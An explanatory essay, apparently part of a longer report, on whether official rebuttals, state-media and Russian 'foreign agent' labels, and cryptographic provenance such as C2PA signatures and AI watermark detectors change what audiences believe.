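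| Gives evidence against the rumour | +0.30 |
| Describes the rumour in detail | +0.25 |
| Has many likes, comments and reposts | +0.12 |
| Shows only comments that the account has selected | −0.09 (no clear effect) |
| Comes from local media instead of local government | −0.06 (no clear effect) |

Evidence made rebuttals more believable, so the authorities missed a chance to gain credibility in more than half of their posts. The effect of punishment is harder to interpret. A reader who trusts the police may assume that they detain people only after an investigation, and so treat a detention as strong evidence. A reader who suspects capture should give it no weight, because such a government punishes people who tell the truth as readily as people who lie, as Li Wenliang's reprimand showed. The average rise suggests that many participants thought like the first reader, or felt that they ought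 to. Most were young, and the sample did not represent the country.

The source made no difference. The model would explain this if readers thought local governments and local media answered to the same people. Chen and Lu's results are averages across all readers, so they can't show how firmly distrusting readers respond.

Haifeng Huang's earlier work on China, *A War of (Mis)Information*, found that rebuttals lower belief in a particular rumour but rarely fully restore confidence in the government unless strong evidence or a widely trusted independent figure supports them. Zhang, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Social Media Misinformation Wars*, tested health debunking by public institutions on 2,769 people in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the United States. Messages with a causal framing backfired among people in Hong Kong and the Netherlands who were cynical about politics, who may see added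 explanation as an attempt to manipulate them.

### Rebuttals that silence without persuading

A government may not mind if people privately disbelieve its verdict, as long as they stop spreading the story. In their working paper *Wedging and Chilling*, Gao and Zhang (2025) studied a case where this seems to have happened. In March 2019, claims about unsafe food at a school in Chengdu set off a wave of protest on Weibo. On the morning of 17 March, the local investigation team announced that the claims were false.

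Gao and Zhang compared posts from just before 11 a.m. that day, when the news began to spread widely, with posts from just after. They reasoned that little else would have changed around then, so they could attribute a sudden jump or drop to the rebuttal. The posts came from more than 20,000 users. Algorithms classified each post by political attitude, by whether its writer accepted the official version, and by whether it tried to spread the story through reposts, tags or appeals for attention.

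Attempts to spread the story fell by almost half, mostly among users the algorithm classed as dissidents. The researchers detected no clear change in political attitudes or in what people believed about the food. They suggest that the rebuttal divided the protesters, because moderate users left and the dissidents were then visibly at odds with everyone else. The rebuttal also made the government's position clear, so dissidents could conclude that others had accepted the official version, or that contradicting it had become dangerous, and stay quiet without changing their minds.

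The choice of moment doesn't rule out censorship as an explanation for this evidence. Officials or the platform may have tightened censorship at about the same time as the announcement, and deleted posts would look much like posts that nobody wrote. Gao and Zhang collected much of their data as the protest unfolded, which reduces this problem. But many of their observations are comments under rebuttals, and Chen and Lu noticed that accounts often close the comments under contentious rebuttals or show only chosen ones. The algorithms are also poor at detecting sarcasm, which Chinese users often use against officials.

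If the result holds, the captured-certifier model misses an important effect of official verdicts. The model describes only belief, which a captured certifier's verdict should not change. But the verdict can still change what people are willing to say, because it shows them the government's position and lets them guess how their neighbours will respond. In a survey that asked the Chengdu protesters only whether they believed the rebuttal, it would have appeared to fail.

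### Governments that sign their own material

Governments can also certify their own content. On 6 October 2026 Government Communications, part of the UK's Cabinet Office, announced a trial of C2PA's Content Credentials on some of its digital material. Anyone can use a free checking tool to see whether a file came from an official channel. "We want you to trust what you see from us," Government Communications wrote, but it gave no evidence that the credentials affect trust. It also told readers they could verify that nobody had changed the content "in a misleading way". A record can reveal a change to a signed file, but here the government judges whether that change is misleading.

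A signature helps with one of the two questions a doubter has. She wants to know whether the government really issued the message and whether the message is true, and her overall belief combines the answers:

belief in the message = *q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *c*.

Here *q* is her estimate of the chance that the government issued the message. She puts the chance that the message is true at *b* if the government issued it and at *c* if someone forged it. Suppose a clip shows the health minister promising that hospitals have enough of a scarce medicine. The viewer finds it on a social network and sets *q* at 60 per cent and *c* at 5 per cent. A valid signature raises *q* to 99 per cent.

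| Chance that such a promise is true if the government made it (*b*) | Belief before the signature | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 94% |
| 40% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 8% | 10% |

The signature raises belief by 35 points for the viewer who trusts the government and by two points for the one who thinks it usually lies about hospitals. It can never raise belief above *b*. If the viewer finds the clip on the government's own website, *q* is already close to 100 per cent and the signature adds almost nothing for anyone. It is most useful on copies shared elsewhere, which are also the most likely to lose their records.

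A signature is more valuable against impersonation, and even citizens who distrust the government can benefit. Someone who thinks a minister lies still wants to know which statements are really his. To accept a signature as proof of origin, she has to believe that the government guards its signing key, which is much easier than believing that it tells the truth. Signatures help less against a forged clip that nobody signed. A forged announcement of a new tax would probably appeal most to people who already dislike the government, and they would have little reason to believe an official denial. They could look for a signature, but a missing one is informative only if the government signs nearly everything it publishes. A trial that covers some content for a few weeks doesn't meet that condition.

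Signatures also don't protect readers from a misleading name. The Global Fact-Checking Network is a real organisation, so it could in principle obtain a certificate and sign its verdicts under its own name. A reader who confused it with the International Fact-Checking Network would then find a valid signature and might trust the verdict more.

Leaked recordings are the hardest case. No government will sign a recording in which a minister admits to hiding deaths, whether it is genuine or forged, so the missing signature is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). But a government that has taught the public to look for its signature could cite its absence as evidence that the recording is fake. Many viewers would probably accept this argument, since Feng's participants marked down genuine news pictures whose provenance records were merely incomplete.

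## Do "state media" and "foreign agent" labels change what people believe?

Source labels such as "state-affiliated media" leave the audience to decide what an outlet's backing implies. In February 2018, YouTube began adding a notice to videos from government-funded broadcasters for viewers in the United States. The notice under videos from the Russian channel RT reads "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government". Facebook and Twitter introduced similar labels in 2020.

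Accepting such a label takes less trust than accepting a fact-checker's warning. YouTube's notice links to RT's Wikipedia page, so a viewer who distrusts YouTube can check the funding without relying on the company. She may still object to YouTube's choice of which outlets to label. *Look Who's Watching* (Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini, 2021) reports that critics attacked YouTube for labelling independent public broadcasters such as the BBC alongside propaganda channels. Twitter's policy covered American, British and French outlets, but the company at first labelled only Russian and Chinese ones. In April 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, it labelled the American broadcaster National Public Radio "state-affiliated media", then dropped all such labels.

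### Labels that nobody sees

Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested YouTube's state media notice in two online experiments with Americans, 580 in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. Some participants watched a film about birdwatching, and the others watched an RT video with no notice, with YouTube's real notice below it, or with the same words shown for ten seconds before and after the clip.

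In April, YouTube's notice about RT's funding was pale grey, and people who saw it were no more likely to know who funded RT than people who didn't. By July, YouTube had made the notice blue. The table shows how viewers responded to the July video, which accused elite American media of inventing stories about Russian interference in elections.

| Version of the RT video (July) | Noticed a label | Knew that RT is state-funded | Trust in outlets like CNN and NBC |
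|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | – | About 41% | 5% lower than in the birdwatching group |
| YouTube's blue notice below the video | 51% | 51% | Lower, but by less |
| Same words before and after the clip | 71% | 64% | Same as in the birdwatching group |

YouTube's notice informed about one in six of the viewers who would not otherwise have known about the funding, and the more prominent version informed about two in five. The prominent version also seems to have protected viewers from the video's message. The evidence for YouTube's notice is weaker, because it prevented only part of the loss of trust. Participants who saw it also watched on YouTube's own site, with other videos recommended at the side, while everyone else watched inside the survey.

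Twitter's tag was a line of small grey text under the account's name, so it was easier to miss. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested it on 2,555 Americans in May 2022, with preregistered hypotheses. Participants rated the accuracy of claims in 16 posts. Six, three true and three false, appeared under the name of Global Times, a Chinese state outlet that few participants had heard of. The researchers randomly varied the tag on these posts, and one group instead saw the label "False information" on false posts.

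| Label on the false Global Times posts | Perceived accuracy (1–4) | Participants who recalled only that kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | – |
| "China state-affiliated media" | 1.99 | 14.6% |
| "Serbia state-affiliated media" | 1.98 | 31.3% |
| "State-affiliated media" | 1.92 | 25.2% |
| "False information" | 1.73 | 52.1% |

None of the three tags clearly changed belief in the false or true claims, or trust in Global Times. The fact-check label lowered belief in the false claims by 0.19 points. Actual recall of the tags was even lower than the reported figures, because 11 per cent of people who saw no labels also reported a state media tag. These participants had passed two attention checks, so general carelessness probably doesn't explain the low recall.

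Betzer and colleagues mainly blame the tag's design, but a rough calculation suggests that poor visibility is only part of the explanation. If the fact-check label affected only the 52 per cent of people who remembered it, it must have lowered their ratings by about 0.37 points on average. If the state media tags had worked as well on the 24 per cent or so who remembered them, average belief would have fallen by about 0.09 points. The researchers estimated a rise of 0.03, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.09, which rules out a fall that large. Memory after 16 posts is an imperfect measure of noticing. Even so, the tag probably gave people who saw it much less reason for doubt than "False information" did, or else it made some of them more doubtful and others less.

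Studies of sharing offer more evidence that the labels have an effect. Betzer and colleagues cite Liang, Zhu and Li, who found that people apparently shared Chinese state media less after Twitter introduced its labels. Engagement with state media also seemed to rise when Twitter removed the labels. But in 2020 Twitter also stopped recommending the labelled accounts, so the algorithm may explain more of these changes than the labels do.

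### Labels that work as a recommendation

A third of Betzer's participants said they had a moderate amount or a great deal of trust in state-affiliated media. Among them, the tags naming China and Serbia each raised the perceived accuracy of false posts by about 0.12 points. The abstract of an earlier draft by Betzer and colleagues mentions this result, but the published one does not. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs a new test. It is plausible, though, because "state media" may suggest a public broadcaster or an official source to some Americans, who would then have no reason to rate its posts as less accurate.

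Bradshaw and colleagues looked for similar reactions among real audiences. They classified 8,071 YouTube comments on 88 videos from five state-funded channels, posted in the three days before YouTube introduced its notice and the three days after. On RT's videos, the share of comments criticising the channel itself fell from an estimated 9 per cent to roughly 3 per cent. RT's videos also received fewer likes per view. They suggest that casual viewers became less willing to click "like", while RT's loyal audience, which does most of the commenting, played down the notice or defended the channel.

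The evidence for this explanation is thin. The sample covered only six days of news, with no unlabelled channel for comparison. It included coverage of the downing of a Russian pilot in Syria on 3 February 2018, the first day of the "after" period. Sympathy for him could have softened the comments under RT's videos even if the notice had no effect. Many commenters also lived outside the United States and never saw the notice.

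### When the audience dislikes the named source

The opposite happened with the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, where critical comments rose from 28 to 45 per cent of the total after YouTube labelled it. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that fewer people knew of the Turkish government's control over TRT World than of Russia's over RT, and that TRT World had a less established following. Viewers could therefore learn something new from the label. The same objections about timing apply, and the sample for this channel was only 438 comments.

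Experiments with named countries support the idea that a label's effect depends on what the audience thinks of the government behind the outlet. Betzer and colleagues describe a Facebook study by Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski in which labels reduced engagement only when users noticed them, and reduced it more when the country was unpopular. Tao and Horiuchi found that tags naming authoritarian countries had no effect on perceived accuracy, while tags naming democracies such as Canada and Japan made posts seem more accurate.

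Betzer's own comparison counts against this idea. Only 19 per cent of participants had a favourable view of China, compared with 41 per cent for Serbia, yet the two tags had the same effect. But most people overlook the tags, so we can't learn much from their effects about people's opinions of the countries they name.

A platform's source label should therefore be most useful when people notice it easily, dislike the government it names and didn't know the outlet was connected to that government. All three conditions held for many of the Americans who watched the RT video with the prominent notice. None of these experiments measured trust in the platform, so they don't show how someone who regards YouTube as an arm of the American government would react to its labels.

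### Russia's "foreign agent" label

Russia requires "foreign agent" labels to be conspicuous. *Cutting off the air supply* (2024), a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group that is itself listed as a foreign agent, describes the rules. Anyone the Justice Ministry lists must begin each publication with a notice that a foreign agent produced or distributed it, in letters twice the size of the main text. In a video, the notice must stay in the centre of the picture for at least 15 seconds and fill at least a fifth of it. Other media must mention the status whenever they refer to a listed person or outlet. Under an earlier version of the rules, the notice on posts by the news site Meduza took up seven lines of a phone screen, according to The Bell's *'Foreign agent' label given to top independent media outlet Meduza*.

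Organisations that break the rules can be fined up to 500,000 roubles. A court fined the rapper Morgenstern over three unlabelled posts, one of which consisted of the word "hi". The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute 'Foreign Agents'* (2025) reports that a single violation can now lead to a criminal case and up to two years in prison.

The label resembles YouTube's funding notice but gives much less information about origin. Wilson Center's *Russian "Foreign Agents" Scenario* explains that the ministry never had to prove that anyone on the list had acted for a foreign party, and that the version of the law in force since December 2022 no longer includes even the idea of acting in a foreign source's interests. The ministry's stated reasons for listing people now include speaking against the war in Ukraine. A reader can reliably conclude from the notice only that the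 ministry objects to the author.

A "foreign agent" label can make readers trust an outlet more if they distrust the ministry that issues it. Suppose a critic of the government thinks the ministry labels 60 per cent of the outlets that report honestly on the war and 10 per cent of those that don't. If she is 50 per cent sure that an unfamiliar site is honest, seeing the label should raise her confidence to 86 per cent. A supporter who starts out equally sure, but thinks the ministry labels 60 per cent of dishonest outlets and 10 per cent of honest ones, should drop to 14 per cent.

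### What Russians tell pollsters

Two pollsters have regularly asked Russians about the "foreign agent" label, and neither is neutral. The state owns VCIOM, and the Justice Ministry declared the independent Levada Center a foreign agent in 2016. PONARS Eurasia's *The Kremlin blamed our work* predicted that the designation would probably put Levada out of business, but Levada still interviews people in their homes. Bellona (2017), an environmental group, noted that respondents to one of Levada's polls on the label presumably didn't know they were talking to a foreign agent.

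Meduza's *Polling shows that Russians just don't care about 'foreign agent' designations* reports a 2021 Levada poll in which 65 per cent of respondents were unaware that the state kept a register of foreign-agent media. Eleven per cent approved of the policy, 19 per cent disapproved and 66 per cent said they didn't care. Meduza was on the register and had an interest in the subject, but probably not in reporting public indifference to it. Regular readers of Telegram channels knew the most about the register and people who relied on television knew the least. The notices therefore mostly reached people who had already chosen the labelled outlets, while the television viewers most likely to believe the ministry seldom saw them.

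Awareness of the "foreign agent" law has grown since the invasion of Ukraine. In Levada Center's *Mass perception of "foreign agents"* (2023), a poll of 1,625 adults, 63 per cent knew of the law, up 21 points in two years. Almost half said that learning a person or organisation had the status would not change their attitude. Thirty-six per cent said they would think worse of them, up from 26 per cent two years earlier, and 4 per cent said better. People who trusted television (42 per cent) and those over 55 (45 per cent) were more likely to think worse of them. The accusation had hardly changed over those two years, but hostility to the West had grown, which fits the idea that the label draws on dislike the audience already has.

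VCIOM's results on the same question are close to Levada's. In September 2023, TASS reported that 40 per cent of VCIOM's respondents said they would reconsider their attitude to an outlet they followed if it received the label. Twenty-four per cent said they would stop using it and 14 per cent said they would use it less.

The pollsters differ more on what the label means, partly because they worded their questions differently. When Levada asked about the law's purpose, about half of respondents said it was to limit Western influence, and a quarter said it was to put pressure on independent organisations. According to BEARR Trust's *Survey of views of ordinary Russians on 'foreign agents'* (2023), 61 per cent told VCIOM that foreign agents were traitors whom unfriendly countries pay to spread lies. Only 16 per cent chose the view that foreign agents defend citizens' rights and that the authorities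 punish them to intimidate others. Respondents may have been afraid to choose the second answer in a state pollster's survey during a war. On a separate question about what foreign agents are, only 18 per cent called them traitors.

Britain's Defence Ministry nevertheless took the VCIOM poll as a sign that the label was working, according to Ukrinform's *UK intel* (2023). VCIOM's later figures are consistent with that view. TASS's *More than 40% of Russians view foreign agents as enemies, traitors* (2025) reports that 65 per cent of those who knew of the law considered the label "rather necessary", up from 54 per cent in 2022. The share was 56 per cent among the youngest adults.

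Few Russians (4 per cent in Levada's polling) say that the label improves their opinion of anyone. In VCIOM's polling, 16 per cent said that foreign agents defend citizens' rights. Even if Levada's 4 per cent all belonged to that group, three-quarters of the group would not think better of an outlet for being on the list. Some respondents may be hiding their view, and regular readers of a labelled outlet may already think so well of it that the label can't raise their opinion.

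### What audiences did

Viewing figures don't match what people tell pollsters. In VCIOM's 2023 survey, 34 per cent said they would stop watching or listening to a favourite artist who received the label, and another 13 per cent said they would do so less often. Sokolov (2023), in *Can the Russian State Cancel Disloyal Artists?*, compared such statements with labelled artists' YouTube view counts and found no discernible drop. If the artists' own viewers had acted as respondents said they would, views should have fallen by at least a third.

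People may have given VCIOM the safe answer. Fans may also differ from the general public, who can easily promise to give up a singer they rarely hear. View counts include people outside Russia, so artists who emigrated may have replaced lost viewers with new ones. Someone can also watch a comedian's videos and still believe what the ministry says about his politics, so view counts are better evidence of loyalty than of belief.

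News outlets may have suffered more. Mediazona, an independent site that covers courts and prisons, told OVD-Info that its views dropped on many social networks after it began displaying the notice. Readers may have trusted it less, or they may have been afraid to share its articles. According to The Bell, anyone who shared a labelled outlet's story was in theory supposed to mention the outlet's status or risk being listed too. Mediazona stopped using the notice in April 2022, after the authorities blocked its site. Some readers rejected the notices, and OVD-Info's volunteers built a browser plugin that replaces them with advertisements for organisations that signed a petition against the law.

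The label can also ruin an outlet financially even if its readers still believe its reporting. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Meduza launched a fundraising campaign within about a week of being labelled because its advertisers had left. In March 2024, Russia banned advertising in labelled media, according to EUAA, the EU's asylum agency.

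## Can cryptography remove the need to trust an institution?

How much a reader believes a "foreign agent" notice depends on her opinion of the ministry behind it. Supporters of signed provenance can fairly reply that a digital signature is different, because anyone with the file and the public key, including the publisher's opponents, can run the same check and get the same result. The reader doesn't have to take the publisher's word that the photograph on her screen is the one it released. If the publisher later swaps the picture or denies having issued it, she can prove that it signed the original.

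The argument that cryptography removes the need to trust an institution is strongest when a reader already has the right key. Someone who copied a newspaper's public key from its printed edition years ago needs no certificate issuer or trust list. Hardly anyone does this, so in practice readers have to believe several things that no calculation can verify.

### What a valid signature leaves open

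A signature shows that somebody used a private key, but not who. Most computers can stop a thief from copying a key, but Young and colleagues explain that these machines do little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key where it is stored. Police could also force a newsroom to sign.

The issuer can fail too. Hypha's *Who took this photo?* describes how hackers broke into the certificate issuer DigiNotar in 2011 and obtained fraudulent certificates for Google, which enabled surveillance of Iranian citizens. The attack succeeded because DigiNotar had lost control of its systems, even though the cryptography still worked.

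A working camera can still produce a misleading picture, since its owner can stage the scene or point the lens at a screen showing an AI-made video. The signed record would correctly show that the camera took the picture.

Most readers see only an icon. Anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture, and Young and colleagues warn that malicious software on a reader's computer could replace a correct verification result. Even tools that haven't been tampered with can give different results, as they did for the AI image that Horshack signed with a Nikon camera.

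### Who decides which signers count

C2PA's Linux Foundation charter makes a Steering Committee responsible for governing the project and approving new members. Steering Members can sit on the committee. General Members can join working groups but not the committee, and Contributors can join only the groups the committee chooses for them. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that took part in the coalition, describes it in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* as consisting mainly of technology and news media companies. WITNESS wants the coalition to build human rights into its governance, and wants oversight to continue after a standard is finished.

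On paper, the trust list appears open to any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the requirements of C2PA's Certificate Policy (C2PA, 2025). The maker of a camera or editing program must pass an evaluation of its product's conformance and security before a listed issuer can give it a signing certificate. The maker may also have to supply live evidence when it enrols, such as a hardware-backed report on the device (C2PA, 2025).

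The checks behind this are weaker than the word "evaluation" suggests. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) says that applicants at first only had to declare that they met the requirements, because auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) listed independent attestation for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that certification still relied largely on companies' self-reports, with no examination of a product's source code or how it worked. They also found that the programme set no security requirements for checking tools.

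Until the end of 2025, developers could buy a certificate from any issuer and ask to have it added to an interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. But C2PA will always treat content as valid under the old rules if it was signed with an interim certificate while that certificate was in force, so the looser standard will affect what readers see for years.

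The stated condition for joining C2PA's list does not include nationality, but a country may still have no listed issuer because none has applied or none qualifies. A newspaper there could sign with a certificate from a local authority, and a checker that follows the list would then show the record as intact but not trusted. The newspaper could instead use a foreign company's camera, or software with a certificate from a listed foreign issuer. That works until the company leaves the market or sanctions forbid the sale.

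A government could respond by keeping its own list and requiring local apps to use it. The same photograph might then appear as trusted in one country and unknown in another. An opposition journalist might want his country's issuer kept off every list, since a government-controlled issuer could refuse him a certificate or sign a forgery in his name.

IPTC's separate list for news publishers, the *Origin Verified News Publishers List*, is meant to protect "established news organisations" from imposters. It names the BBC, CBC, WDR, DW and AFP as its first publishers. All five are large Western organisations, and four are public broadcasters. A small outlet in exile may need this protection more than any of them but could find it harder to show that it is established.

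### A strong record and a weak one behind the same icon

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so the doubts in its own researchers' report carry some weight. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a record, a watermark and a fingerprint, and only 20 gave high confidence. In those 20, either the file carries an intact record that matches it, or its watermark leads to a stored record that matches it.

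Even then, the signer's statements may be false. The researchers thought Microsoft could affirm that the statements were accurate if it had both generated and signed the file on its own secure servers, so the highest level of confidence available depends on trusting Microsoft.

Records made on ordinary computers are much weaker because the owner can usually modify the program that writes them. Records made on phones are stronger because Android and iOS can detect tampering with the operating system and shield apps from one another. The report concludes that conventional cameras without an internet connection cannot produce high-confidence results unless the maker builds a protected area into the hardware.

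C2PA has responded with security levels for signing certificates. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* announced two levels at the programme's launch and named Google's Pixel 10 as the first device to reach the higher one. Golaszewski's team changed a photograph's recorded location on a Pixel 10 Pro without detection, so a high level doesn't protect everything a reader may see in the record.

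The levels help only if readers can tell them apart, and Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how platforms should display them. An invented example shows the harm of using one icon for both levels. Its percentages are shares of all genuine pictures and of all fakes.

| Record | Genuine pictures that carry it | Fakes that carry it | Belief after seeing it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
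| High security | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Low security | 10% | 4.9% | 67% |
| The same icon for both | 20% | 5% | 80% |

Careful signers would lose most of the benefit of their care, and careless or dishonest ones would gain unearned credibility. Young and colleagues therefore advise that public checking tools show only high-confidence results or clearly mark the others. This would protect readers from misplaced trust, but it could also hide a genuine record made on a cheap device.

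Viewers can be misled even when every record is accurate. In one attack from the report, someone takes a genuine photograph of an event and uses an AI tool to retouch an insignificant corner. The tool truthfully records that AI modified the picture. A crude checker displays "AI-generated", so the attacker discredits real evidence without forging anything. A checker that shows the original picture and the retouched corner would defeat the attack, provided viewers look at them.

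### Who can test a watermark detector

Google DeepMind now lets anyone check for its watermark, including in content from partners such as Nvidia. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, however, Anthropic limits the detector for its watermark in Claude's text to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies with legal duties of their own. A member of the public who distrusts all of these cannot run the test independently.

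An outsider with access can measure a detector's average error rates. She can make a thousand images with the company's generator, crop and compress them as a social network would, and count how many the detector misses. She can then submit photographs she took herself and count the false alarms. Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many photographs. If the detector flags none of 3,000, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 pictures like hers.

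No test of this kind can confirm the result for one disputed clip. If a company, or a government leaning on it, made the detector misreport a single embarrassing video, the detector would still work correctly on everything else. A signature doesn't have this weakness, because a doubter can check it with software she wrote herself. Publishing the detector would let her do the same for a watermark, but Young and colleagues note that someone who knows a watermarking method can forge the mark.

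Google's Gemini app adds further uncertainty because it mixes the watermark check with the model's "own reasoning". In its guidance, Anthropic gives no error rates for its text watermark but warns that a positive result is not conclusive, since people also use Claude to proofread or translate their own work. A refugee's testimony translated with Claude could therefore carry an AI watermark even though every fact in it came from her.

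### Public logs

Engineers have proposed several ways to reduce how much people must trust any one party. The simplest is a public log that its operator can only add to. Each new entry includes a hash that depends on all the earlier ones, so altering an old entry would change every later hash, and anyone who had kept a copy would notice.

Secure websites already rely on logs of this kind. Issuers record the certificates they create, so a site's owner can search for any she never requested. Syverson and Gerakines (2026) point out in *Onions in the ATmosphere* that a log typically has up to 24 hours to include a certificate, and that an unrequested certificate can be discovered only after it has been issued, and only if somebody checks the log.

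A ministry could log the hash of each statement on the day it published it. If it later replaced the text, anyone could show that it had, which is useful to people who expect it to do so. Logging wouldn't stop the ministry from recording a false statement. The method also assumes that everyone sees the same log. An operator could show one version at home and another abroad unless independent observers compare copies. Bluesky, a social network, keeps its users' identity records in such a log. Syverson and Gerakines note that the company still controls it, although there are plans to move it to an independent organisation.

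### Several independent vouchers

A reader can also require more than one party to vouch for a key. Suppose she is 50 per cent sure that a key belongs to an exiled newspaper, and thinks each party has a 50 per cent chance of being captured. If these parties confirm keys at the same rates as the earlier certifiers labelled videos, one confirmation should raise her confidence to 66 per cent, two to 79 and three to 88.

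These gains depend on the vouchers being independent. If one ministry secretly controls all three, she should end no higher than 66 per cent, however many seals she sees. Cryptography can show that three different keys were used, but not whether independent parties control them. A press association, a foreign university and a trade union would probably be harder for one party to control than three companies with the same regulator.

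### Trusting a voucher only for what it knows

Syverson and Gerakines argue that trust should also depend on context. Certificate issuers normally vouch for anyone who passes their checks. Under contextual trust, a newspaper vouches for its own reporters and a chamber of commerce for local shops. A reader's software would accept the *New York Times* as an authority only on who works there.

In the paper's example, Alice wants to endorse Bob as a journalist in the town of Springfield:

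1. Alice signs a statement that Bob's account belongs to a Springfield journalist.
2. Bob accepts it, so nobody can attach him to an organisation against his will.
3. Either Bob stores the signed endorsement with his own posts, or Alice keeps it and Bob's account points to it.
4. A reader's software checks the signatures, and then whether the reader has chosen to trust Alice on this subject.

Storing the endorsement with Bob keeps it available if a censor blocks Alice's server, while storing it with Alice lets her withdraw it when Bob leaves the job.

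Bluesky's existing badges show how hard this is to extend. Syverson and Gerakines counted 7,835 verified accounts among 45 million, or about one in 5,700. Twenty verifiers had issued badges, but 85 per cent came from Bluesky itself. Bluesky requires people to be notable in their field and region, so an unknown witness to a shooting will rarely qualify.

The proposal covers accounts, not photographs, and parts of the software are unfinished. A bigger difficulty is that someone has to choose which vouchers a reader's software trusts. Syverson and Gerakines expect some vouchers to come preconfigured, as browsers' lists do, and most people never change such settings. Readers who did choose might pick only vouchers from their own political camp. They would then accept more but still disagree with everyone else.

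### Secure hardware

Another approach relies on chip makers. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor where a program can run without interference, in principle even from the machine's owner. The manufacturer embeds a signing key in the chip, and the chip signs each result together with a measurement of the program that produced it. A remote user can then confirm that the expected program ran unaltered.

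*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses this to certify facts about private data. The system fetches documents from, say, a bank or an online shop, and a language model inside the sealed area reads them and issues a signed conclusion. A shopper could prove she has long experience with espresso equipment without showing her purchases. A payment company could prove that a review found its code deletes card numbers, without revealing the code. A newsroom might use a similar design to show that it had checked a source's documents, though the researchers didn't test that.

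The reader no longer has to trust the operator, but must trust the hardware and the company that hosts it. The prototype runs on Intel and Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and Google signs the report on what the Intel chip measured, so someone who distrusts American technology companies gains little. Researchers have also forged reports from one family of AMD chips, and others have extracted the signing key by tampering with a machine's memory. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude physical attacks by assuming that the machine is somewhere like a reputable cloud provider's data centre.

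That assumption is reasonable for a server but poor for a camera. Young and colleagues want protected hardware in cameras too, but a propagandist who owns a camera can spend months trying to break its protections. A successful attack also has lasting effects, because a credential from a compromised chip stays valid after it is issued.

### Proving that an edit was permitted

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. For an edited photograph the statement could be

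"I know a picture *P* that this camera signed, and the published picture *E* equals *f*(*P*)",

where *f* is a permitted edit, such as cropping or blurring a face. The camera signs *P*. The editor applies *f*, computes the proof and publishes it with *E*. The reader's software checks the proof against the camera's public key and never sees *P*.

C2PA requires trust in the editor or the editing program, and a zero-knowledge proof of the edits would remove that need. A newsroom could blur a face without releasing the original photo. But the proof still depends on a trustworthy camera and on experts designing and programming the proof system correctly. Someone also has to decide which edits to permit. A crop can remove a man holding a gun, and no proof can show whether leaving him out was fair. Breckenridge and colleagues add that each type of zero-knowledge credential needs its own custom circuit,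 a formal description of what it proves, which non-experts can't read.

### People who can't safely sign

A provenance system that works too well can endanger some people. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, examines how governments and companies could use provenance records against the people who make them. According to WITNESS (2026), about thirty experts reviewed the report, which contains seven scenarios and identifies three routes to harm: misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture and faulty implementation.

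Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a scenario in which a fictional documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. By default, the program adds these details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

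Leaving the name out of a record may not be enough to protect a person's identity. WITNESS also describes a state that collects records from an online store and uses their times, places and device identifiers to map an activist photographer's movements over months, even though no single file would look sensitive. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines ways of connecting commercial and government identity systems to the records. Those connections would make it easier to link such profiles to a person.

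A law could require what now happens by accident. WITNESS points out that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA specification. It thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding what they can reveal. WITNESS gives these warnings even though it generally supports AI transparency rules. But its scenarios are hypothetical, so they are not evidence of how often such things happen.

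Checking a file's provenance can also expose the reader. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because the method it permits involves asking an online service about the certificate. They argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect readers better. Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, describes checks in Gemini for signed-in users, so someone who verifies a protest video there gives Google both the clip and an account name. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* shows that signed records can be checked privately, since its tool runs in the browser and the file never leaves the device.

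Refusing to sign also has a drawback, because a missing record casts more doubt on genuine footage as credentials spread. Young and colleagues cite recordings of human rights abuses as a case where formal tools may not be available. A government could also frighten witnesses out of signing and then point to the missing signature. Implied authenticity has the opposite effect, so the two could partly cancel out on the same feed.

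### Optional names, redaction and pseudonyms

Defenders of the standard have answers to most of these objections. The extension in the filmmaker's case, described in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person document a connection to a file, but the basic procedure doesn't require it. C2PA signing certificates go to products, so a photograph can carry a valid record that names only the camera or app. The filmmaker's problem would largely disappear if software left the identity field off until the user switched it on.

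C2PA also lets people redact certain statements from a signed record, such as where they took a picture. Golaszewski's team suggests using additional signatures to record each redaction. A reader could then see that someone had removed the location, which is better than seeing an invented one.

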